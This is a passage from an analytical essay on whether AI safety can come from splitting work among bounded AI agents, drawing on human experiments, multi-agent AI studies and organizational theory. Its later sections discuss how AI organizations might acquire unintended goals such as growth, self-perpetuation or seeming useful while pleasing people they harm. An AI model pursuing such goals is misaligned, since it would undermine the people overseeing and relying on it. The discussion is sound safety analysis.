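Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these problems than working alone. They had made no rigorous comparison with solo players. Practice might also have helped, and some players had already begun to label their notes so that others would know what to skip. The 40 problems received 48 hours of work in total, an average of 72 minutes each, which might not have been enough for one person to solve the harder ones. The 41-player chain is stronger evidence, because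 it had several times as long as the organizers expected a solo player to need.

### One step of an argument at a time

Ought, a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step (Ought, 2020). Evans (2020) explained in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the experiments involved no machine learning and were meant to test whether proposals like Christiano's were viable.

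An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the main claim with smaller claims, and each of those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Some judges saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the smaller claims were true. Others saw one smaller claim with its quotations. The argument passed only if the judges' combined estimate was high enough at every step.

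Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which averaged about four steps, judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so they were right 69 percent of the time. They also caught weak steps in some false arguments.

But Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates, and the threshold for accepting a claim, after seeing the data. Two other choices gave 59 and 55 percent accuracy, while rejecting every claim would have given 51. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, even though no argument was long. Simpler arguments, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, did about as well, at 65 percent, so the experiment did not clearly show that splitting the argument further helped.

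The judges' mistakes show that they lacked context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seems to support the claim. But the whole review makes clear that the critic meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had finished college. These clues were scattered through the review, and the second expert couldn't fit them into a 200-character rebuttal.

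In another case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims mentioned politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement, so judges accepted the main claim. But the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic approach to history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review showed what the argument had left out. This looks like a fault in the rules, and Ought proposed letting people write their rebuttals as claims.

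Larger trees would need much more reliable judges. If every claim above the bottom level rests on four others, an argument with two levels has five steps to check and one with five levels has 341. Suppose the judges wrongly reject a good step 1 percent of the time, independently at each step. A true claim would pass all five steps with probability 0.95, but all 341 with probability 0.03. A more lenient standard would let more true claims through, but also more false ones.

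Ought listed many reasons for caution, including that its own employees had written claims to suit small trees. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive. That seems fair, because the experiment tells us more about what goes wrong than about how often it happens.

### When everyone can see the whole problem

Mathematicians had already tried splitting up the work on a hard problem while letting everyone see the whole problem. In 2009 Timothy Gowers started what became the Polymath Project by posting a research problem on his blog and inviting anyone to help solve it. He encouraged people to post small, half-formed ideas instead of going away to work alone.

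The first problem was to find a new proof of a theorem about a game like tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. If the board has enough dimensions, anyone who marks a fixed share of its squares, however small, must complete a line. The group found a proof in about six weeks.

Polymath contributions could be as small as a relay player's, since a single comment might only suggest a special case or point out a mistake. But everyone could read the original problem and the whole discussion, and could keep thinking about it for weeks. The participants, including the Fields medalist Gowers, were also much stronger mathematicians than most people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. Polymath does show that people can divide original research into small contributions when they can all see the whole problem and discussion.

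### Does every problem divide?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people hardly needed experiments like Ought's, because offices already provide the evidence. He described his essay as an uncharitable rant, harsher than his considered view. He called Christiano's tree the Infinite Bureaucracy. He wrote that most real bureaucrats are decent people honestly trying to help, but their organizations are still bad at many things. Coordination and people who can connect one specialist's work to another's are both scarce.

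Wentworth's favorite examples involve only two people. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. He expects that an owner who is an expert in contracts will usually write a much better contract than the two working together. He saw the same thing in technology firms, where a designer who could program did far better than a designer working with a programmer. People seem not to have found a general way around this, despite having had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to do so.

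He had also heard from a participant in the relay that the shared document was mostly useless, that people kept repeating one another's work, and that eventually somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Supposedly it was usually the same person. This account is second-hand, and Goldhaber and Evans did not report it, but it matches Shah's prediction.

An engineer who commented on the essay described a milder version of the difficulty. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their understanding of the task overlaps heavily, because a problem with a laser, for example, may be easiest to solve by changing the software. The engineer thought that replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

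Another commenter objected that companies obviously divide work, and that the most valuable start-ups tend to have more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success also leads firms to hire, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He agreed that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. But he argued that making advanced AI safe requires solving every part of the problem, so a single part that people can't split without missing something crucial would defeat the approach.

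That argument is strong against a tree in which everyone has ten minutes, but weaker against organizations, which can give one person a year to work on an indivisible problem. NASA divided up the work that followed from John Houbolt's idea for reaching the Moon, but not the idea itself. Drexler's proposals also allow very capable systems in any role, so not every problem has to be divided into tiny pieces, but somebody has to notice which ones can't be and give those to a member with enough time and information.

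### Are human institutions a fair comparison?

Shah thought Wentworth was relying too much on existing institutions. Shah expected less office politics among copies of one AI system that were simply trying to do the task than among employees. (Wentworth and Wei Dai later argued about how much of the trouble in human organizations comes from conflicting interests.) Designers could also spend years working out an elaborate way for the copies to cooperate. A company has to teach its procedures to each new employee, so its training costs rise with its size, whereas developers could train one model and copy it.

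Wentworth accepted the point about training, but said that if the approach depended on such preparation, testing it on people should be a high priority. We can learn little about the effect of training from the relay and Ought's experiment, because most participants had hardly any time to develop good habits together. A navigation team with as little practice as the relay players would probably run aground.

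Shah also argued that human organizations may be too small to show what such a tree could do. If every member can ask two questions, a tree with 100 levels has roughly 2^100 members, or about 10^30, and no human organization comes close. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that any failing method could be defended by saying it might work at a large enough scale. His answer seems right unless there is some further reason to expect a change at larger scale.

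### Short of time, or short of ability?

The relay players could program and Ought's judges could read, and the experiments made neither group less intelligent. They struggled because the researchers had limited their time or information. General ability evidently helps people little when they can't find out what the problem is.

This is a problem for Drexler's later proposals, which rely on these limits. But employers rarely apply them so severely. A physicist at ATLAS may see only a small part of the experiment, but sees it for years and can ask nearby colleagues about the rest. A one-month limit would give most members plenty of time to catch up. Ten minutes might be more than enough for an AI system that can read ten pages in seconds. Faster reading wouldn't have helped Ought's judges, though, because they weren't shown the sentences they needed.

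De Prony's adders had even less context than the relay players but did much better, because planners who had seen the whole problem gave each of them a job that made sense by itself. Each relay player had to both plan and carry out the work in the same ten minutes. Goldhaber similarly came to think that people should start by deciding exactly what each piece of work must return to whoever asked for it.

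These experiments do not settle whether Christiano's threshold exists, because they did not vary their members' ability. To look for it, researchers would have to give groups of different ability the same problems and the same turns, then keep adding members to see which groups kept improving and which got stuck.

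## Do teams of AI agents support the argument?

Experiments of this kind are much easier to run with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, picking an action such as a web search, reading the result and then picking the next action. Its designers choose what text it receives, which tools it may use and when it stops. An agent has only the information that its designers show it, its tools return or it learned in training, while a human clerk also brings outside knowledge that can't be removed for an experiment. Several agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal form an AI organization. Researchers can run the same organization a hundred times and change a single feature.

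### A million moves without a mistake

The best evidence for very small roles comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *D* disks takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks, and MAKER made all of them correctly. Leading models of 2025, working alone and writing out every move, could usually manage five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

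MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next agent. Nothing else carries over, so no agent has to read through thousands of earlier moves, which tends to make language models less accurate.

If a single agent chose each move and was right 99 percent of the time, the chance of getting every move right would be less than one in 10^4500. MAKER therefore puts the same question to several copies of the model and keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. This takes only *k* votes when the copies all agree, and more when they disagree.

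Suppose an agent gives the right answer with probability *p*, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. Every sequence of votes that elects the right answer has a mirror image that elects the wrong one, and the first is (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*),

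and the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

(1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

If each agent is right 99 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99 percent chance. A task a hundred times as long would need a lead only about one vote larger. The agents in the real run made roughly one mistake in a thousand when they kept their answers short, so a lead of three was enough.

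This reliability is fairly cheap. If each answer costs *c*, and a fraction *v* of the answers pass some basic checks, the expected cost is about

*c* *s* *k* / (*v* (2*p* − 1)).

For the 20-disk puzzle, that comes to a little over three million short answers. The cost rises steeply if each agent has to make *m* moves before anyone votes. Leaving the checks aside, it becomes

*c* *s* *k* / (*p*^(*m* − 1) (2*p* − 1)).

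If agents get each move right 99 percent of the time and the target is a 95 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle, giving each agent 1,000 moves instead of one makes the job about 17,000 times as expensive. An agent would get 1,000 moves in a row right only once in 23,000 attempts, which is also how often Simon's watchmaker Tempus finished a watch.

These voters were all copies of one model, so they were likely to share some mistakes. To reduce these, Meyerson and colleagues rejected any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Confused agents tended to reason in circles, and about one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong. The researchers had first used a program to repair badly formatted answers, but this let through more cases in which two agents were wrong about the same move.

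Even so, move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. Several agents read the wrong end of a list as the top of a peg and tried to put disk 13 onto disk 14, although ten smaller disks were on top of it. The right answer eventually won, but nobody could say why this move was harder than the others.

### The strategy came from outside

Every agent received a winning strategy along with the puzzle. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The researchers also decided in advance what would count as one step.

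Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish insight, which means finding a strategy, from execution, which means following it, and they set out to test only execution. A programmer could replace all their agents with a few lines of code, much as Babbage replaced de Prony's adders with gears. Language models could also have done the planning, since they usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one. But the puzzle is famous, and its solution was presumably in their training data.

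In a smaller experiment, agents also split up the problems themselves. Some agents split a long multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the best way to split it. Other agents solved the pieces, and another vote decided how to combine the results. With enough votes, the team solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers, and it did better than a single agent on both. This is a small working version of Christiano's tree, and it improved as it gained members. But schoolbooks explain how to break up a multiplication, and nobody has written the equivalent for most research problems. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be broken down this way, or would take too long to break down.

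A drawback of isolating agents this much is that an agent that sees only the current position can't tell that an earlier move was wrong. *LEAD* (2026), which tests one-step agents on two puzzles, the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, calls this a "no-recovery bottleneck".

### When does a team beat one agent?

Most AI teams give their members much bigger jobs than moving one disk. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a team that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the search and hands parts of it to subagents, which work at the same time and report back. Anthropic reports that the team scored 90.2 percent higher on the company's own tests than a single agent running the lead agent's model.

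One test question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. Few tasks are easier to divide, because the directors of one firm have almost nothing to do with the directors of another. The lead agent could therefore give different companies to different subagents. The single agent searched slowly, one search at a time, and failed.

The team could also use far more tokens, and Anthropic attributed its success mainly to using enough of them on the problem. Constellation Research reports the company's estimates that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. A team therefore typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, and some of its advantage may come from the extra tokens rather than from its organization.

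Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, separated the two by giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. They compared four kinds of team. In the first, members worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent directed the others. In the third, members debated as equals, and the fourth combined a lead agent with debate. The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, model and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows the change in average score compared with one agent for five of the six sets of tasks.

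| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The two extremes differ in whether agents can work in parallel. A financial question may call for news, company filings and calculations, and several agents can look into these at once. The steps in crafting have to happen in order. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team with a leader assigned one agent to look up the recipe, although that took no time. It had a second agent check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the crafting to a third. The messages between them used up much of the budget.

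The best arrangement gained only 9 percent on web research, the task closest to what Anthropic's team does. This makes it more likely that a bigger budget produced most of the 90 percent, but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of tests differ.

Adding agents generally stopped helping on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This counts against the expectation that teams will replace large models, because each improvement in the models leaves fewer tasks where adding agents is worthwhile. The best models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old, and today's models would exceed 45 percent on many more tasks. But people also give better models harder work, so teams may remain useful.

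Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results. It explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the combinations they had held back to test it. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise, since each combination was tested on only 20 software problems.

They also estimated that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams where a lead agent checked the work. Those numbers measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller, with teams failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as a single agent.

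### How AI teams go wrong

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley studied how teams of AI agents fail. They collected records of more than 1,600 runs by seven popular systems and found 14 types of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the three groups these fall into: badly specified tasks or roles, members misunderstanding one another or working at cross-purposes, and failure to check the result properly.

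Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not fix all of this. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their warning that even "organizations of sophisticated individuals" can fail catastrophically when the structure is flawed. This supports part of the argument from organizations, since it means structure matters separately from the members' ability. It also means a designer who assembles capable parts may get something worse than any of them.

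Several of the failures resemble those of human committees. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied teams of AI agents that estimated the probability of future events. In one case, the agents criticized one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The plotter on Hutchins's ship had once taken bearings and could often tell when a number looked odd. These agents could presumably have questioned what they received too, but nothing in their roles prompted them to do so.

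*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that AI teams may have such problems more often than human teams, because language models think differently from people. Testing the members one at a time also won't reveal every problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can come from how components interact, even when each works as designed.

People can at least look for the cause of a failure afterward, because the agents' messages leave a record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 184 failed runs in which human reviewers had identified the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The researchers had to drop seven of the records they gathered because each had more than 200,000 characters, too many for anyone to read in one pass.

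### Nine hundred and fifty agents and an enzyme

A much larger team, reported in September 2026, consisted of about 950 agents running Anthropic's model Claude. They searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unfamiliar enzyme system. Its DNA contains repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) noted that nobody yet knew what the system does.

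Others soon disputed how independent the search had been (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

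Whether people or Claude steered the search matters a great deal for who gets the credit, but less for the argument from organizations. If people steered it, they did the job that Gertrude Blanch did for her human computers. Otherwise Claude, a general model, did that job. Either way, something with broad abilities decided where to look and what counted as odd. Using 950 agents mostly sped up the search, since agents can search different parts of a database at the same time.

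### General models in narrow roles

Almost every team described so far consists of copies of one or two general models. The subagent that looks up board members could also write a sonnet or find the bug in a program. Its instructions limit what it sees and does, and its designers can stop it after ten minutes, but neither limits its abilities. Calling one copy "the critic" and another "the planner" also changes their behavior but not their abilities.

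So these experiments provide a lot of evidence about limits on information, authority and time, but very little about limits on ability. The teams also still rely on an opaque learned core, however clearly they are organized.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, raised a similar problem with Drexler's theory in 2023. Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-2. As Barnett read it, Drexler pictured developers training a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. That makes sense when training takes little computing. When adequate performance requires an enormous amount, it makes more sense to train one foundation model, a general model that developers can then adapt to many tasks with little extra computing. Drexler used "general intelligence" as a name for the whole collection of services, but a foundation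 model already contains much of that intelligence in a single component.

Barnett thought Drexler's theory needed updating but might still be right at its core. A commenter on his essay argued instead that AI was moving toward one huge unified system. The commenter said that copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had the same memories and nearly the same values, and showed no sign of forming factions. Barnett answered that GPT-4 didn't plot or coordinate with its copies, and was still the kind of bounded service Drexler had described. Another reader remembered Drexler saying that all the services might fit on one floor of DeepMind's building, so the theory never required many separate developers.

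Drexler reviewed his own report that year and conceded part of the point. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single general technology, the language model, could now provide translation, summaries, medical answers and computer code. He drew the encouraging lesson that "generality facilitates specialization." A general model needs only some extra training or a page of instructions to take on a narrow role. He also accepted that general agents now looked easier to build than he had expected.

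Drexler is right that a general system can do a narrow job, as a juror or a shop assistant does. But this defense drops the more surprising half of the 2019 idea, since the general competence now comes first and the organization serves to confine it. That might still be a good way to make AI safer, but it doesn't avoid the need for a general mind.

### Can assembled services compete?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had expected some of this trouble in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. He described a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

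One of Ngo's examples was writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how to split that understanding between several services, or how a service that understood the ideas would work with another that wrote the essay. He accepted that capable AI could have modules, but doubted that people could specify or even understand them without making the system uncompetitive, because training often produces better divisions of the work than people do.

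Ngo also observed that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services needed similar abilities, developers would save effort by merging them into one system, preferably one that could learn new tasks quickly. This describes what happened fairly well. He was less prescient in finding it plausible that AI services would replace people at most difficult mental jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly all of them better than people. Instead, general models became the basis for most of the services.

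Kim and colleagues' results suggest that whether a team can compete depends on the task. Teams of agents won easily at financial analysis and lost badly at crafting. But the agents were general models, so even the wins don't show that a team of weak services can compete.

### Small specialists and one large model

A fairer test would compare small, specialized parts with one large general model. Little evidence of this kind exists, and most of it concerns single steps or tools.

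In MAKER, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong, and found that some fairly small models did about as well as more advanced ones trained to reason at length. Among the OpenAI models, o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors. The cheaper gpt-4.1-mini made slightly more, but with voting it would reach the same reliability at far lower cost, so the researchers chose it for the full run. This result favors using weaker parts, but the job was to follow a two-sentence rule, and gpt-4.1-mini, though small by the standards of its industry, can discuss nearly any subject.

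Biology has examples of parts that really are narrow. Luebbert and her team asked several AI agents to download genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database that virologists use to track diseases and develop tests. Even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent when the team gave the agents gget virus, software made for the purpose. A single-purpose tool thus made up for a weakness in much more general models, though somebody still had to know that the tool was needed and what to ask it for.

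Protein design works in a similar way. In a 2026 campaign, Claude models designed proteins meant to attach to 15 different targets, with little human involvement after the first instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, more than 20 percent of the designs succeeded, although the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90 percent. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins in the laboratory, expects work in this field to be divided among general models that interpret the goal and plan the work, specialized models that predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones, and automated laboratories that make the proteins and measure the results.

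Commercial products are also organized this way. In Claude Science, research software from Anthropic, the user talks to a general coordinating agent that can use more than 60 specialized skills and data connections and start other agents when needed.

In these cases narrow parts do much of the work, sometimes better than a general model could, so Drexler was right to expect that specialists would stay useful. But each arrangement still uses a general model to decide what the problem is and which specialist should handle it. De Prony's mathematicians and planners did that job in the 1790s, and so far nobody seems to have shown that a group of narrow AI systems can do it as well.

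Ngo had also singled out this role. He argued that a service that combines all the others to perform any task would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor complicated plans. He guessed that Drexler would want to build this overseer from bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether an overseer made of parts could keep up with one that wasn't.

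## Do organizations acquire goals that nobody gave them?

Even if an overseer made of bounded parts could keep up with a single general mind, critics would still worry about what goals the whole system would pursue. An emergent goal is an aim that an organization's behavior serves but no one set. If organizations regularly acquire such goals, a designer could give every part a harmless assignment and still end up with a harmful system.

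Drexler answers that a limited task gives a system no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, and he defended this view most fully in the 2019 report. He accepted that even a narrow aim can have enormous consequences if nothing limits how far a system goes to achieve it. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

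But Drexler argued that nearly all practical tasks are, or can be, limited in scope and time. A translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and making it more intelligent doesn't change that. Developing a new service, choosing between services and checking their quality are also separate jobs, and each has to end without undue cost or delay. Gathering power would only waste resources. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that doing such a job as well as possible means using fewer resources.

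This is a good argument about a single system with a single task. But human organizations also run largely on limited tasks with budgets and deadlines, and researchers have found several ways that they drift toward aims nobody chose. Some of these ways depend on members looking after their careers and salaries, which AI members might not have.

### When the rule becomes the point

In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy and personality, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a means can turn into an end, which he called the displacement of goals. An office needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and, as a safety margin, demands more discipline than the work requires. After some years the staff value the rules for their own sake. This does little damage in ordinary cases, but in an unusual case the staff keep applying a rule that no longer serves its purpose.

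His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had traveled on an American ship as a member of an American expedition. They said they could not treat the expedition's base, Little America, as American soil. The lawmakers who wrote the residence rule are unlikely to have wanted to keep out people like Balchen.

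Merton partly blamed career incentives, such as pensions and promotion by seniority, which reward officials who conform. The rest of his explanation requires only training that rewards the means, so it could also apply to AI models, which developers train on scores that stand in for what they want. A reviewing agent trained to check that every report cites three sources might approve a report that cites three useless ones, much as the robot in the maze might head for a green door that isn't the exit.

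Limiting what members can see could make this worse, because a reviewer who knows only the rule can't notice when it has stopped helping.

### Officials and their budgets

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that every large organization ends up under the control of a few people. His main case was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which campaigned for democracy and so should have been among the least likely to end up that way.

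Michels wrote "who says organization, says oligarchy," and he thought the process began for practical reasons. A party with hundreds of thousands of members needs full-time officials to run its newspapers, funds and campaigns. They learn things ordinary members don't know, which makes them hard to replace. Many of these officials had been manual workers and could not easily go back to the factory, so they had a strong personal interest in keeping the party safe and grew cautious about the revolution it was supposed to bring.

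The pattern has exceptions, although he called it an iron law. In the 1950s Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues studied the American printers' union, where two organized parties regularly replaced each other in office through elections.

The economist William Niskanen proposed a simpler motive for officials in a 1971 book about government bureaus. In his model, as Friedman explains it in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, bureaucrats want large budgets because controlling more money makes them more important. The legislature knows what each level of service is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what each level costs. The bureau therefore picks the largest output that costs just less than it is worth to the legislature, and exaggerates the cost of any smaller output.

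Suppose *Q* parks are worth 100*Q* − *Q*² thousand dollars a year to a city council, and each park costs $60,000 a year to run. The council would do best with 20 parks, which are worth $1.6 million and cost $1.2 million, because the 21st would add only $59,000 in value. But the parks department can expand to 40 parks, whose value and cost are both $2.4 million. If it claims that 20 parks would cost $1.6 million, the council has no reason to prefer the smaller number. The department then doubles its budget, and the council loses the $400,000 net benefit it could have had from 20 parks.

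Later tests gave the model limited support. *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) tested its predictions about the demand for public services and for public employees, and found that existing research supported neither. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) describes the record as mixed, citing a 1991 survey of two decades of tests. Testing is difficult because the predictions depend on how closely the legislature watches the bureau.

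Officials' opinions don't fit the model very well either. Government Executive (2002) reported a study by political scientist Julie Dolan, who found that senior career officials in the US government wanted less spending than the public did on programs from welfare to Social Security. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an official who wants a smaller government can still want their own department to grow.

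Niskanen soon revised his theory. *Bureaucrats and politicians* (1975) describes officials as pursuing wages and perks, and attributes the size of a bureau's discretionary budget to how the government rewards them. On that account, officials without wages or perks would have no reason to inflate a budget.

AI members with no careers or salaries would therefore lack most of the motive that Michels and Niskanen described. Designers could accidentally restore that motive, for example by giving more computing time to whichever unit reports the most work. A language model trained on human writing might also imitate office politics without gaining anything from it. The practical half of Michels's argument doesn't depend on self-interest, because a coordinator that has more knowledge than the other members is hard to replace whether or not it tries to keep its position.

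### Organizations that outlive their purpose

In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to what his doctors diagnosed as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. It became known as the March of Dimes, after its fundraising campaign. The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. Polio cases in the United States fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

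The foundation had largely achieved its purpose, but it still had local chapters across the country and an unusually successful way of raising money. In 1958 it announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis. The sociologist David Sills, who had studied its volunteers, wrote in *The Volunteers* (1957) that he expected the foundation to find a new purpose, partly because many volunteers already saw it as more than a campaign against one disease.

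The case is less sinister than some accounts suggest, because the foundation's leaders chose its new purpose openly and donors who disliked it could stop giving. If the foundation acquired any goal that nobody gave it, that goal was survival for its own sake. Salaries explain only part of this, because most of the people involved were unpaid. AI members presumably wouldn't miss the meetings or the sense of doing good, as volunteers might. But the owners of an AI organization that works well would probably look for another use for it, since redirecting it would be cheaper than building a new one.

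In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that 148 of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 had survived to 1973. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, note that Kaufman knew his sample favored old, durable agencies. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that the sample left out every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973. The sample also covered only the executive departments, whose agencies may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

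Lewis instead followed 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reported this as 59 percent, although Lewis's own article gives 62 percent. Agencies were most at risk when their political opponents gained power.

The work of the agencies that ended usually continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave its remaining tasks to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis also counted an agency as ended if it changed its name, location and functions, even when its staff stayed on. So in government the task often outlives the organization, nearly the reverse of what happened at the March of Dimes.

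Boin and colleagues looked at 63 federal bodies created during Roosevelt's first term. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007. The eight that provided emergency relief lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. Many agencies therefore disappeared along with the need for them. Others lasted for decades. The Federal Helium Reserve, which Congress set up in the 1920s to supply airships, still existed in the 1990s.

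Eleven of the 63 bodies had an expiry date in their original rules. They lasted almost 22 years on average, compared with about 30 for the others. The group is small, and a few long-lived bodies could account for much of its average. But this suggests that the deadlines Drexler trusts may do little if somebody can keep renewing them.

### Growth without a motive

Selection can also lead an organization to serve an aim that none of its members has. To illustrate this, the economist Armen Alchian in 1950 imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. Before long, everybody still driving is on that road, although nobody chose it for its gas.

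Selection can favor growth in the same way. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 organizations happen to seek growth, perhaps because of a founder's temperament. Suppose that size protects them, so that 2 percent of them close each year, compared with 8 percent of the others. After 50 years, about 36 of the growth-seekers and 14 of the other 900 are left. Growth-seekers have gone from a tenth of the organizations to almost three-quarters, although no organization has changed its behavior.

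Something like this may have happened to Roosevelt's agencies. Boin and colleagues found that those that began with no other government organization above them lasted 36 years on average, while those that began inside an existing one lasted 23. Many of the survivors were independent from the start, so their independence need not mean that they fought for it. They also found that the effects of an agency's original design changed as it aged, so no single feature protected it throughout.

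Evidence from business supports selection less well. Among more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009, an old company was about as likely to disappear in a given year as a young one. About half were gone within a decade. In the invented example, by contrast, the share of organizations that close each year halves over the 50 years, because the fragile ones close first. Perhaps real conditions change so quickly that what protected a company in one decade doesn't help in the next. Some companies disappeared because another firm bought them, and their habits may have survived inside the buyer.

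Removing careers and salaries would not stop selection. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that AI faces different pressures from living things because developers select models for how well they perform tasks, not how well they preserve themselves. That describes training fairly, but selection continues after training because companies keep, copy and fund the AI systems that customers continue to use.

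Drexler described this in 2019. The best way for AI systems, like other software, to avoid being scrapped is to provide valuable services without disrupting their own operation, and they usually acquire resources by competing to provide such services. This pressure rewards systems for being useful if customers judge the services accurately, but otherwise it rewards them for seeming useful or being hard to give up. In the same report, he warned that AI systems would have enormous scope to please the people they harm.

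### Three judges and a contract

Groups can also reach conclusions that most of their members reject, even if all the members are honest and none are competing. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court that must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The law holds the defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

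| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
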